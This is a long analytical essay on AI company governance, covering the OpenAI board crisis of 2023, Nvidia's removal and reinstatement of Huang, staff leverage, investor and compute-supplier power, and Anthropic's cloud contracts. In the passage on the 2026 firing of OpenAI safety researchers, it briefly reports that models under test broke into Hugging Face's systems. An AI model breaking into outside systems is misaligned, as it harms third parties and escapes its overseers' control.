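Call a board's case strong if its evidence would persuade a fair-minded employee that the dismissal was right. Suppose that an employee starts at even odds, so that out of 200 such dismissals, 100 rest on strong cases and 100 on weak ones. Boards with strong cases usually explain themselves, but 30 per cent don't, for reasons like those above. Boards with weak cases have less to show, and 90 per cent stay silent. The employee will then meet 30 strong cases and 90 weak ones among the unexplained dismissals, so the chance that a silent board has a strong case is 30 out of 120, or 25 per cent. Bayes' rule gives the same answer:

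P(strong | silence) = (0.5 × 0.3) / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.25

The result depends on the gap between 30 and 90 per cent. If lawyers persuaded 60 per cent of boards with strong cases to stay silent, the probability of a strong case would fall only to 40 per cent. If every board stayed silent regardless of its evidence, silence would carry no information and the employee should stay at even odds. OpenAI's directors had witnesses to protect and a file they could not safely publish, so their silence was weaker evidence against them than it looked. The sworn testimony of 2026 suggests that they had a better case than most of their staff thought.

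Now suppose the silent board shows its evidence in confidence to someone else, who tells the staff only whether the dismissal was justified. The staff start from the 25 per cent estimate they formed when the board stayed silent, and their new estimate depends on how well that person can tell strong cases from weak ones.

| Who sees the evidence | Endorses strong cases | Endorses weak cases | Chance of a strong case after an endorsement | After a refusal |
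|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent outside reviewer | 80% | 20% | 57% | 8% |
| Reviewer inclined to side with the board | 80% | 60% | 31% | 14% |
| Well-informed staff leaders | 90% | 10% | 75% | 4% |

The independent reviewer would endorse 24 of the 30 strong cases and 18 of the 90 weak ones, so 57 per cent of the endorsed cases (24 of 42) would be strong. An endorsement would therefore lead staff to more than double their estimate that the case is strong, even if they saw no screenshots. They would learn little from a reviewer who approves most cases. Staff leaders do best in this example because it assumes that they know the people and events involved, though in practice they may also be loyal to the founder or afraid of him. An endorsement from someone loyal to the founder would be especially persuasive because it would be rare.

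Confidential disclosure is also risky for the board, because if the people who see the evidence refuse to back it, the board is worse off than if it had stayed silent. OpenAI's staff saw what looked like such a refusal. Murati and Sutskever knew the evidence better than anyone, and within three days both wanted Altman back. Their reversal was a judgement about the consequences of the dismissal, but the staff couldn't tell that apart from a judgement about Altman's honesty, and could reasonably have inferred that the evidence was poor.

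If confidential review became normal, a board that refused it would look worse than a silent board does today. Economists call this unravelling. Those with the best evidence disclose it, which makes the rest look worse on average, so those with the next best evidence disclose too, until only those with no good evidence stay silent. The process stalls when disclosure is expensive or harmful to those disclosing, or when outsiders can't verify what they are told. A trusted reviewer reduces both problems.

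### Investors' reactions to departures

In *Stock Prices and Top Management Changes* (1988), Warner, Watts and Wruck studied 269 listed American companies between 1963 and 1978 and found that share prices did not react, on average, when a change in top management was announced. An average of about zero can hide large rises and falls. When a board dismisses a chief executive, investors learn that it has acted on a problem, which is good news, but also that the problem was serious enough to require a dismissal.

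In Britain, by contrast, Dedman and Lin (2002) found in *Shareholder Wealth Effects of CEO Departures* that share prices tended to fall, particularly when the board had dismissed the chief executive or he had left for another job. They studied companies in the first half of the 1990s, many of which had not formally announced the departure.

A sudden death comes closer to an experiment, since it needs no explanation from the board and reveals nothing about the executive's performance. Johnson, Magee and colleagues (1985) studied 53 sudden deaths of senior executives and found that share prices tended to rise when the executive had founded the company, apparently because investors thought some founders had stayed too long.

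These findings are hard to apply to OpenAI. Boards mostly dismiss chief executives after bad results, but OpenAI's chief executive had just overseen one of the fastest product successes on record. The studies also can't isolate the effect of silence, because boards choose when to explain a dismissal, and those that stay silent may have had worse problems to begin with.

### Nvidia in November 2026

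OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman, a co-founder and the chief executive, on 17 November 2023. It said he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" but gave no examples. Within days, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and reinstated him. OpenAI announced his return, with a new initial board, less than a week after his removal.

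Nvidia's board opened an investigation that day, and two days later its independent members hired outside lawyers, led by a former acting US attorney. The company at first meant to keep Huang in his job during the investigation, according to *What we know after Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia's CEO* (Grantham-Philips, 2026). On 11 November, reports emerged of another affair, with an executive who worked directly under him. He resigned the next day. CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns* (2026) reports that the board had already been preparing to remove him.

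Nvidia gave no reason for Huang's resignation in its announcement and thanked him for his "immeasurable contributions". It did announce a succession plan, under which Colette Kress, the chief financial officer since 2013, became interim chief executive and Harvey Jones became the board's first chair. The company also began a search for a permanent successor among internal and external candidates. Nvidia's shares fell sharply that day but closed only a little over 4 per cent down.

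Five days later Jones gave analysts a general reason. He said Huang had resigned after disclosing "personal behavior inconsistent with the company's code of conduct, standards, and cultural norms", and refused to take questions about it. Hanson (2026), in *Nvidia Shuts Door on Jensen Huang Comeback*, notes that eight analysts asked questions for about 20 minutes and none mentioned Huang by name. That morning Huang had publicly offered to return. Jones replied that the board had unanimously accepted Huang's resignation and did not intend to reinstate him.

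The business looked healthy. Quarterly revenue had doubled to a record $115.8 billion, but the quarter had ended before the scandal broke, so the figure doesn't show how Nvidia would do without Huang. Kress promised to be "disciplined in how we commit capital", and Reuters' *‘Business as usual’* (2026) judged that she had passed her first test. Investors were less convinced, and by 21 November the shares were on their longest slide since 2008 (Dina, 2026, *SEC examines Nvidia accounting as shares log longest slide since 2008*).

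Staff opinion is harder to judge. Almazora (2026) reports in *Back by popular demand* that a petition for Huang's return gathered 206,000 signatures. Many signers were current or former employees, but others were investors and admirers, so the total is weak evidence of how Nvidia's own workforce divided. Some employees had told the press about Huang's relationship with a subordinate. The technology industry was less divided. The startup investor Paul Graham wrote that everyone in tech except the board thought the board had made a huge mistake.

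On 23 November, 11 days after Huang left, the directors voted unanimously to take him back. President Trump, who had recommended former Apple head Tim Cook for the job on the day Huang resigned, had publicly called for Huang's return. Huamani and Madhani (2026), in *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*, quote Trump as saying, "The board decided to do what we wanted them to do." Nvidia acknowledged "input from senior levels of the United States government" and announced that the board was now "satisfied with respect to Mr. Huang's candor". As at OpenAI, the public learned that candour had been at issue but not what had satisfied the directors.

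The shares opened 33 per cent higher, at $165.57, against a record of $239.24 in October. That jump is the best available measure of what investors thought Huang was worth to the company, but it overstates his value. Investors also learned from the announcement that the government did not regard him as a security risk, which made harsh official action against Nvidia less likely. The earlier fall is also an imprecise measure, because the sell-off had hit other AI companies too, as Nolan (2026) points out in *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang*.

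Most of the gain did not last. On 4 December Nvidia said it could not file its quarterly report on time. Senior managers had failed to report their relationships as company policy required, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia delays 10-Q, admits management failings as scrutiny over Huang mounts* (2026). The company said the wrong "tone at the top" had left it without effective internal controls. By the end of that day the shares were at about $132, almost 45 per cent below their record, according to Inquisitr's *Nvidia delays quarterly report over Jensen Huang probe, shares fall 7.8%* (2026). They had been at roughly $124 before Huang's return. The credit-rating agency S&P had meanwhile put Nvidia on watch for a downgrade because his departure and return had exposed weak oversight by the board.

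A listed company can therefore stay silent on the day a chief executive leaves and still have to explain much of it later. Nvidia has to report on its internal controls, which had failed partly because of the conduct it had declined to discuss. Huang also answered questions about the affairs before a Senate committee on 3 December. The public waited three weeks for this information, while comparable testimony about Altman took two and a half years and a lawsuit.

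Unlike OpenAI's board, Nvidia's opened an investigation before the founder left, used outside lawyers, and had an interim chief executive who stayed in the job and supported the company's position. Its decision still collapsed. Evidently, neither better preparation nor public knowledge of the reasons is enough when powerful outsiders want the founder back.

The parallel is imperfect, though. Huang formally resigned, and newspapers had reported the explanation that the company withheld, so Nvidia's silence left people far less to guess at than OpenAI's did. Nvidia has no charitable mission that might require a board to accept a loss of value. Its shareholders elect its directors and can sell their shares within seconds if they dislike a decision, so the share price responds to a board's mistakes every day. A chipmaker with long supply contracts and products already on order can also carry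 on for a while without its founder. And the people who signed Nvidia's petition asked the board to change its mind, while OpenAI's employees had told their board that they would leave.

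## The power of staff who threaten to leave

OpenAI's employees had no legal say in who ran the company. They did not elect its directors and had no trade union. But OpenAI was worth little without its roughly 770 employees, and many of them could find well-paid work elsewhere within days. By threatening to leave together, they gained more actual power over Altman's dismissal than the directors who had ordered it.

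### The letter of 20 November

The letter began circulating on Monday, three days after the dismissal and hours after the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear. The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) quotes the signers' charge that the directors had "undermined our mission and company" by the way they removed Altman and Brockman. The staff demanded that every director resign and that both men return. They also wanted new independent directors and, according to Mobile World Live, named Bret Taylor and Will Hurd, the former congressman who had left the board earlier that year. They threatened to go to Microsoft, which had offered to hire them all, if the board refused.

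*OpenAI Staff Threaten to Quit Unless Board Resigns* reports that the signers wrote only that they "may" quit, though they also warned that they would act "imminently" if the board did not meet their demands.

News reports gave different totals for the number of signatures, mostly because reporters counted at different hours. About 500 people had signed when the letter became public on Monday morning, according to Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns*. Coinspeaker's *Over 700 OpenAI Employees Threaten to Resign Unless Board Steps Down* counted about 734 at 5:10 p.m. Eastern time, and The Irish Times gives 747 for the end of the day. Some early reports also put the staff at 700 instead of 770, which overstated the share of employees in the first wave. By Monday night about 97 per cent of the staff had signed. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) noted that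 the Associated Press could not confirm that every signature was an employee's, but a few dozen false names would have made little difference to the board.

Shontell (2023) wrote in *The OpenAI saga is far from over* that, as she understood it, one of OpenAI's venture-capital investors had helped draft the staff's letter. Even if that is true, the investor could not have made 700 people sign it.

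The staff got most of what they asked for, though Hurd did not come back and D'Angelo kept his seat.

Sutskever was among the first few hundred to sign, although the letter called for his own resignation. The Irish Times reports that staff had pressed him all weekend to change sides. Ortutay and O'Brien report that he later testified he had wanted to save the company. WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster* quotes him: "I felt like I put my life into it." He held a large stake, but said in his deposition that he had not worried about losing it. He never withdrew his charges against Altman, so his signature is evidence of how likely he thought a collapse was, but little evidence of whether he thought the dismissal was deserved.

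### What the employees stood to lose

Much of the staff's wealth was in OpenAI shares, which had no public market. Employees could sell them mainly through tender offers, organised sales in which investors buy from existing holders. When the board acted, Thrive Capital, a venture-capital firm, had made a tender offer for employees' shares that valued OpenAI at $86 billion and was due to close in early December. Shontell wrote that the money had not yet been wired and that the deal was "as good as dead" without Altman.

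The tender offer tied employees' money to Altman's return as well as to the company's survival. Suppose an engineer held shares worth $2 million at the tender price and planned to sell half of them. If Thrive withdrew, she would not get the $1 million in cash she expected within weeks, even if OpenAI did well under Shear. She might sell the shares later at a good price, but she would have to trust a board that had just surprised everyone.

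DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* relays a Business Insider interview with an employee who thought Altman was "not the best CEO" but added that "millions and millions of dollars and equity are at stake". Others plainly admired him or believed that the board had behaved badly. Since money and conviction both gave employees reasons to sign the letter, nobody can say how many would have signed for either reason alone.

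### When leaving pays

A simple model helps to explain why the threat was believable. An employee's stake is worth S if the company survives and nothing if it fails. A job elsewhere is worth M. If she thinks the company will survive with probability p, staying is worth p × S on average, so leaving pays when

p < M / S

Suppose an employee's best outside offer is worth 20 per cent of her stake in OpenAI. She should stay if she thinks the company has at least a 20 per cent chance of surviving. If another company then offers her something worth 90 per cent of her stake, the threshold rises to 90 per cent, and she should leave even if she still thinks OpenAI has an 85 per cent chance of surviving.

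Microsoft's offer raised M for everyone at once, and other companies were recruiting too. Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, promised to match the pay of any OpenAI researcher who sent him a CV, and Mustafa Suleyman invited them to his start-up, Inflection. An investor told the Financial Times, in a report carried by The Irish Times, that rivals were "crawling all over" the staff. According to the same report, OpenAI's customers were making enquiries at Anthropic and Cohere in case OpenAI fell apart, which also gave employees a reason to lower p.

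The chance of survival, p, also depends on what colleagues do, because an AI company that loses most of its researchers probably fails. The simplest assumption is that p falls one for one with the share of staff who leave, so if a tenth of them go, the company has a 90 per cent chance of surviving. An employee with the poor outside offer should then leave only if she expects more than 80 per cent of her colleagues to go, while one with the good offer should leave if she expects more than 10 per cent to go.

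Employees can't see who will leave, but they can see who has signed. Suppose that each of them guesses that half of the signers mean it:

| Signatures (of 770) | Expected departures | Believed chance of survival | Best choice if M is 20% of S | Best choice if M is 90% of S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 94% | Stay | Stay |
| 200 | 100 | 87% | Stay | Leave |
| 505 | about 250 | 67% | Stay | Leave |
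| 747 | about 375 | 51% | Stay | Leave |

Leaving becomes worthwhile at 154 signatures if outside offers are good, but not even at 747 if they are poor. Each new signature slightly lowers everyone's estimate of the company's chance of survival, which gives the next person more reason to prepare to leave. The company can therefore end up with nearly everyone staying or nearly everyone leaving, in each case because the others do, and a public list of names can move it from one outcome to the other in a day.

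The numbers are invented, and the real relationship was surely not linear. Losing 30 particular researchers might have done more damage than losing 300 other people. OpenAI under Shear might also have kept a third or a half of its value, so the stake was not all or nothing. Both points change how many departures it takes to start a rush, but a good outside offer still lowers that number.

### Why signing costs less than leaving

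An employee who leaves gives up her salary, her unvested shares (those she hasn't worked long enough to earn) and perhaps her right to live in the country. Some of the signers say in *OpenAI staff are putting their visas at risk* (Carter, 2023) that their visas depended on their jobs. An employee with such a visa has a low M, because a new employer must sponsor her before she can start, and she would think hard before resigning. She risked much less by signing, because she was joining hundreds of others in a conditional threat and could still stay if the board refused to give in.

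Unlike leaving, signing could also help employees save their stake. If the letter worked, Altman would return, the tender offer would go ahead and nobody would have to move, so even employees who had no intention of joining Microsoft had good reason to sign. A former employee told Business Insider that the threat "was sort of a bluff that ultimately worked", and DailyAI reports that many staff were relieved not to have to go.

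The Irish Times cites a person with direct knowledge of the talks as saying that on Monday the directors were prepared to test whether staff would really quit. In the model, that would have been a bad bet if the outside offer was worth 90 per cent of the stake, because only 78 people would have had to leave before the rest would do better to follow. If slightly more than one signer in ten meant it, the rest could have been bluffing on Monday and still have had good reason to resign by Wednesday. With the poor offer, more than 616 people would have had to leave first, and the board could reasonably have waited.

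Not signing became riskier during the day. The first signers took a risk, since the board still ran the company and might have punished them. By the time 700 people had signed, the board could hardly punish anyone, and Altman looked likely to be in charge of the staff again, at OpenAI or at Microsoft. Anyone who held out would have been one of a few dozen and easy to identify. The last couple of hundred signatures are therefore much weaker evidence of what people thought than the first 500.

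### Murati's account and Toner's

Murati gave the strongest first-hand evidence that the danger was real. She testified that OpenAI "was at catastrophic risk of falling apart", according to Khaleej Times, and that she had pressed the directors for a fuller justification. A month after jurors heard this, she was asked at a Bloomberg conference what would have happened if she had not acted, and she replied, "I think quite likely OpenAI would have imploded." In the same interview, *Thinking Machines’ Murati on AI’s Next Chapter* (2026), she said she stood by the criticism of Altman she had given the board, but that the directors had no transition plan and had given little thought to bringing the staff along.

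Mira Murati was well placed to judge the danger to OpenAI, but she had also helped to create it. Field reports in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* that her name came first on the staff letter. Colleagues deciding whether OpenAI would survive would have taken careful note that its chief technology officer, who had been chief executive until the night before, was ready to leave. In a description that the Bloomberg interviewer read out, Toner said Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize she was the wind".

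Murati's evidence supports the view that the company would have collapsed if the board had held out against the letter, but it doesn't show that Altman's absence alone would have destroyed the company. If Murati had stayed on as chief executive and told the staff that she had seen the evidence and supported the decision, many might have waited. In the model, the company survives if staff wait.

Toner disputes what the signatures meant. According to Gizmodo, she said in 2024 that employees had heard only two options, to bring Altman back or to see OpenAI destroyed, and she also mentioned the money they expected from the tender offer. But she put most weight on fear, saying that staff had seen Altman retaliate against people who criticised him and "were really afraid of what might happen to them" (quoted in Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member*).

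Her account is compatible with a wide range of real support. Suppose everyone who wanted Altman back signed, along with some of the doubters. If half of the doubters signed, a total of 97 per cent means that 94 per cent of the staff were genuine supporters. If nine in ten doubters signed, genuine support was 70 per cent, and if 19 in 20 did, it was only 40 per cent. The estimate depends almost entirely on how freely a doubter could refuse, which we can't tell from the count.

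Fear probably explains the late signatures better than the early ones. About two-thirds of the company had signed by Monday morning, when Altman held no office at OpenAI and the board had just refused to take him back. Some of those people may still have been afraid, because they expected to work for him at Microsoft. But Toner also had a reason to prefer fear as the explanation, because she was defending a decision that the staff had rejected. Nobody held a secret ballot, which would have shown whether the staff meant what they signed.

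### The exit agreements

In May 2024, six months after the letter, a Vox investigation based on hundreds of pages of leaked documents showed that employees had reason to fear speaking out. OpenAI had pressed departing employees to sign an agreement never to disparage the company, and to keep the agreement itself secret. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI could also exclude former employees from tender offers, leaving them with shares they had no practical way to sell.

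Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, refused to sign the agreement and expected to lose shares that made up most of his family's wealth. In June he helped organise a public letter from current and former AI company employees who wanted to be free to warn about risks. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* argued that the group made few specific allegations against the company, though people bound by such an agreement have good reason to avoid specifics.

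Altman apologised for the terms and said that he had not known of them and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares. The company told former employees that it would not do so in future, whether or not they had signed. It released them from the non-disparagement promise, except where the promise was mutual, and dropped it from the standard exit papers. It later agreed to let former employees sell shares in tender offers on the same terms as current employees. Confidentiality duties remained, so people who left could now criticise the company but not publish what they had learned there.

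Under the old terms, staff who backed the chief executive in 2023 ran less financial risk than a lone researcher who wanted to criticise him when leaving. Someone who resigned alone in protest could lose S, and her outside job might replace only part of it. When 700 people threatened to leave for one rich employer, that employer had a reason to make up their losses, and OpenAI could hardly have enforced the terms against them all while trying to persuade them to stay.

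### Whether staff power protects only founders

In 2026, OpenAI's employees put pressure on one of its founders, Greg Brockman. He had given $25 million to Leading the Future, a political fund that supports candidates who favour light regulation of AI, and had planned to give another $25 million. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026), a Semafor account based on internal messages, begins on 1 June, when Jason Kwon, by now the chief strategy officer, showed staff a draft company blog post about AI policy. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that by the start of October Brockman had told staff he had no plans to make the second donation.

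This shows that employees can change a founder's behaviour without threatening to bring down the company. But Brockman conceded little. He had testified that spring that he owned about $30 billion of OpenAI shares, so the donation was less than a thousandth of his stake, and nobody was asking him to give up his job or any power over the company. The staff were also pressing him to stop doing something, which he could do alone and immediately.

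Employees who fell out with the company itself did much worse. At about the same time, OpenAI dismissed three safety employees, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of a July incident in which models it was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, an outside research group that OpenAI had asked to audit the incident.

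In a statement quoted in *OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers accused of sharing confidential material* (Riley, 2026), OpenAI accused the three of breaking its rules on "accessing and handling sensitive company information" but gave no specifics. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company spoke of a pattern of misconduct and did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face incident.

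The researchers give a different account. Korbak said managers told him, but did not put in writing, that he was dismissed over how he communicated with METR. He described that communication as his job. A security guard took his badge and walked him out. Wang said the company accused her of opening an executive's email. She said it had given her the access for recruiting and that she had asked the IT department to remove it. In a joint letter on 8 October, the three denied leaking to the press and said such abrupt dismissals were making their former colleagues "afraid to speak".

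Outsiders can't tell who is right. OpenAI has a real interest in controlling who sees its security arrangements, and its accusation may be sound. Whistleblower law probably does not help the researchers, as Nolan (2026) explains in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*. But the company treated three of its employees much as its old board had treated Altman. It dismissed them suddenly, said they had broken its trust, and published no examples. Altman came back because nearly all the staff threatened to follow him. The 2026 dismissals caused argument inside the company and a protest from a congressman, but no ultimatum on the scale of the 2023 letter.

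This may be because, in the model, three departures barely change a large company's chance of survival, so colleagues who thought the dismissals unjust had no financial reason to act and some reason to keep quiet. The same was true in 2024, when Jan Leike, who co-led a team working on the safety of future AI models, resigned and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". A researcher who resigns over safety can embarrass the company and inform the public, but the resignation doesn't put colleagues' financial stake at risk.

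Staff mobility can also hurt founders. In January 2026 several key employees left Thinking Machines Lab, the start-up Murati had founded after leaving OpenAI, and returned to OpenAI within days of one another. *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026) presents this as part of a fierce struggle for talent. No board had acted against Murati, and her position as founder did not keep them. Employees' threats to leave therefore help whoever they think will protect the value of their shares, founder or not. At a successful company, that is usually the person who has been running it.

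OpenAI's growth has probably made a mass departure harder to arrange. In 2026 it had about 4,500 employees, and its valuation had risen to $730 billion. If the staff owned a tenth of the company at both dates (an invented share), a rival could have matched 90 per cent of their stakes for about $8 billion in 2023, but would need about $66 billion at the 2026 price. Few companies would pay that much for people who might not all come, so a threat by the entire staff to leave would be less believable now, although a rival could still afford the few dozen researchers whose loss would hurt most. Employees also have far more money to lose if a dismissal frightens investors. Most would therefore still have good reason to sign a letter like the one in 2023, but a board would have more reason to doubt that they would leave. Anthropic's employees could also object through their Class E shares, which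 carry votes.

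## The power of investors and computing suppliers

OpenAI's employees could threaten to leave together because Microsoft was ready to hire them all. Microsoft also supplied the computers that OpenAI ran on and was its largest investor. It had no seat on the board, so it could not stop the directors from dismissing Altman, but it had considerable influence over what would be left of the company afterwards.

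### Microsoft's hold on OpenAI in 2023

Microsoft had invested about $13 billion in OpenAI, $10 billion of it in a deal made in January 2023. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), an essay in the Harvard Law Review, notes that a large part of this was believed to be credit for Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service, rather than cash. It cites a Semafor report, published the day after the dismissal, that OpenAI had received only a fraction of the $10 billion. Paying in instalments gave Microsoft more power than paying in full would have, because it could hold back the next instalment. OpenAI could have sued over a missed instalment, but a lawsuit would have taken months and OpenAI needed the computers every day. Altman had told an interviewer earlier that year that OpenAI's work would be effectively paralysed if Microsoft cut it off from its servers.

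There is no public evidence that Microsoft threatened to do this, and doing it would have hurt Microsoft, whose own products used OpenAI's models. Outsiders could not tell whether a change of chief executive would have allowed Microsoft to stop paying, because the full contract was not public. But any new chief executive would have needed more computing within months, and the directors had not asked Microsoft beforehand whether it would keep supplying OpenAI.

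Microsoft also had rights to use OpenAI's technology. During the crisis, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that it would not matter if OpenAI disappeared tomorrow, because "We have all the IP rights and all the capability" (The American Bazaar). He added that Microsoft was "below them, above them, around them". Windows Central reports that lawyers asked him about the disappearance remark at the 2026 trial. In court he said he had been telling customers that they could count on Microsoft. He also testified that the agreement gave Microsoft rights to OpenAI's intellectual property but no control over the company, according to Redmond Channel Partner (2026), citing the *Wall Street Journal*.

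Nadella had a motive to play down Microsoft's control, since Musk was suing Microsoft along with OpenAI (Piedmont Exedra, 2026). But the distinction he drew is fair. Microsoft could go on selling products built on the existing models if OpenAI collapsed, so the directors could not assume it was desperate to keep OpenAI alive under its new management. In principle the directors had a counter-threat, because OpenAI had promised that licences for AGI would not benefit investors, but they could not use it that weekend because nobody thought OpenAI had built AGI.

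Microsoft had rights to OpenAI's existing models but depended on OpenAI's staff to build the next ones. In 2022, as Microsoft prepared to invest the $10 billion, Nadella wrote in an internal email that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. IBM had relied on Microsoft for the software in its early personal computers and later lost its lead in that market. GeekWire reports that Nadella described the investment in court as a "one-way door". He also testified that he had feared Altman or his team would join Google or start a rival.

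The job offer dealt with that fear. Hours after the board appointed Emmett Shear, Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research team at Microsoft, and Microsoft soon promised jobs to the rest of OpenAI's staff. "We wanted to hang on to the band," Nadella testified, according to Courthouse News. Microsoft already had the computers and the rights to the models, so hiring the staff would give it nearly everything of value in OpenAI without the board.

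The offer also cost Microsoft very little unless the directors held out, and Altman never took the job. Microsoft's shares had dropped on news of his dismissal, and Fortune credited Nadella's response with adding $63 billion to the company's market value.

Nadella testified that the directors never explained the dismissal to him, and that he had assumed "some jealousies" or poor communication were behind it. A full explanation might not have changed his mind, because he would still have wanted to keep the researchers from joining Google. But it would have given him a reason to wait before making an offer that left the board almost no bargaining power.

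### Investors who had accepted nonprofit control

According to press reports at the time, Thrive Capital, whose tender offer was weeks from closing, also wanted Altman back, and Sequoia Capital and Tiger Global tried to get him reinstated. Investors drew up a list of candidates for a replacement board, reportedly including Bret Taylor, who later chaired it. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* cites a Bloomberg report that outside investors were pulling out of deals to buy employees' shares, and that some considered valuing their own stakes at zero. Such a write-down takes no money out of a company, but it can make employees doubt the value of their own shares.

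Some investors reportedly also looked into suing the board, but they had a weak case. Normally only a fellow director or the state attorney general can sue to enforce the duties of a nonprofit's directors, and in Delaware even donors lack that right. The investors had also accepted capped returns and the priority of the mission, and OpenAI had advised them on its website to view an investment "in the spirit of a donation". To win, they would have had to show that somebody had deceived them or broken a specific promise, and nobody had promised that Altman would stay.

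This protected the directors in court but may have left them badly informed. The essay suggests that a board with no shareholders to answer to could not easily tell how Microsoft and the staff would react. At an ordinary company, directors planning to dismiss a successful chief executive have to consider the next shareholder vote, and often consult the largest shareholders. OpenAI's investors had no vote to object with, so their first response was to withdraw money and back the other side.

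### The argument about amoral drift

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales used the term "amoral drift" in 2017 for the tendency of listed companies to shed their social commitments over time. Suppose a bidder offers to buy a company and run it more profitably but more harmfully. A shareholder would gain $500 by selling, but would pay $10,000 to prevent the harm. If her shares have a one in 100,000 chance of deciding the outcome, refusing to sell is worth only 10 cents to her, so she sells. If the other shareholders reason the same way, the bid succeeds even though most of them would prefer it to fail. Directors who want to keep their jobs therefore adopt the harmful strategy before any bidder appears. Many directors also believe, wrongly in Hart and Zingales's view, that the law requires them to maximise share value.

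Their remedies include dual-class shares and boards like those of charitable foundations, which take power from ordinary shareholders. Roberto Tallarita, a law professor, applied the idea to AI companies in the *Harvard Business Review* two weeks after Altman's return. OpenAI already had a foundation-style board, but profit-seeking outsiders had still defeated it.

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* tries to explain this by arguing that OpenAI and Anthropic guarded against shareholders when the danger came from "superstakeholders". These are employees and suppliers who own a large stake in a company's future profits and whose work or equipment it can't do without. Young companies need scarce researchers and computers but can't pay for them fully in cash or easily borrow, so they pay partly in shares, which creates superstakeholders.

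Owning shares also changes what a computing supplier wants. A supplier that is only owed rent prefers a steady customer and gains nothing if a gamble pays off. One that also owns shares will favour riskier and more profitable plans, and unlike an ordinary shareholder, it can cripple the company by withdrawing its computing.

The essay offers this as speculation about what happened at OpenAI, and the Market Basket case is a good reason for caution. In 2014, workers and suppliers who owned no shares in the grocery chain overturned its board's decision because they were hard to replace. At OpenAI, then, the shares may better explain why staff and Microsoft took the side they did than why that side won. The argument is stronger over the longer run, because after 2023 OpenAI replaced safety-minded directors mostly with people from business and government, and then dropped its limits on investors'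 returns.

The remedies the essay considers are hard to apply. A company could grant staff more shares for meeting safety targets, but someone would have to measure safety, and such awards usually pay out after three years, while some harms could take decades to appear. It could also raise money through cheap debt that converts into shares if the founders abandon the mission. Conversion would shrink existing shareholders' stakes, giving them a reason to defend the mission, but few lenders want such debt. Tallarita, whom the essay quotes, concluded that good corporate governance can help for a while but that "the government should quickly recognize its inevitable role in AI safety".

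### Whoever pays for the computers

A simpler explanation is that a company that needs vast amounts of computing must satisfy whoever finances it, whatever its charter says. A lender or a landlord would set conditions, just as an investor does. *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (Axios, 2026) reports that Altman made a version of this argument at the 2026 trial, testifying that a for-profit structure was the only way to raise the money OpenAI needed. On this view, accepting investors' terms is part of the mission, because a laboratory that can't afford computers will have no influence over how AGI turns out.

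The argument is right about the dependence, but people can use it to excuse unnecessary concessions. A company's need for money does not show that it had to make each concession to investors, and the managers who judge how much money it needs are often the ones who gain from the concessions. Investors will also accept strict limits on their power if they like the company enough. They bought $81 billion of Anthropic's shares in November 2026 knowing that a trust with no financial stake elects most of its board.

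Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard think such investors are making a mistake. In a paper whose abstract LexBlog reprints, they object that OpenAI and Anthropic take money from profit-seeking investors and then let "self-appointed mission guardians" decide how much profit to give up. They found only one precedent, the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's under Unilever, and say that its guardians harmed the investors and achieved the opposite of their mission. Governance Intelligence's *OpenAI, Anthropic and the governance risks of ‘self-appointed mission guardians’* (2026) also describes their concern that investors supply the capital without having the final say. A single precedent is weak evidence, but investors who share the concern can protect themselves through contracts, which a company's charter does little to restrain.

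### The contracts of 2026

Anthropic's stock-market filings show how large these contracts have become. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) put the company's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion in late October. By the final prospectus in November, its contractual commitments had reached about $900 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure (Zinner, *Anthropic After the IPO*, 2026). The Amazon agreement alone covers up to 5 gigawatts of capacity (Axios, *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership*, 2026), about the output of five large nuclear reactors.

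The headline total includes both firm commitments and plans that could change. Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276 billion whether or not it uses their machines, but it pays only as they deliver the capacity, according to Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*. The other terms below come mainly from Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, and from KSL's *Exclusive-Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*, a Reuters report.

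| Supplier | Anthropic's commitment | Its other ties to Anthropic | Terms on ending the deal or defaulting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion, to 2033 | Owns 13.4%; up to $10 billion more in financing | Anthropic can leave only over a serious breach that Google fails to fix |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion, to 2036 | Owns 14.6%; up to $15 billion more in financing | Anthropic can leave only over a serious breach that Amazon fails to fix |
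| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion, to 2033 | Owns shares | As for Amazon, but Anthropic can also cancel capacity that never arrives |
| Broadcom | $125.2 billion, over five years | Bought about $1 billion of shares; will lend up to $42 billion | A default can make much of the lease due at once |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion, into 2029 | Competitor | From early 2027, either side can cancel on 90 days' notice |

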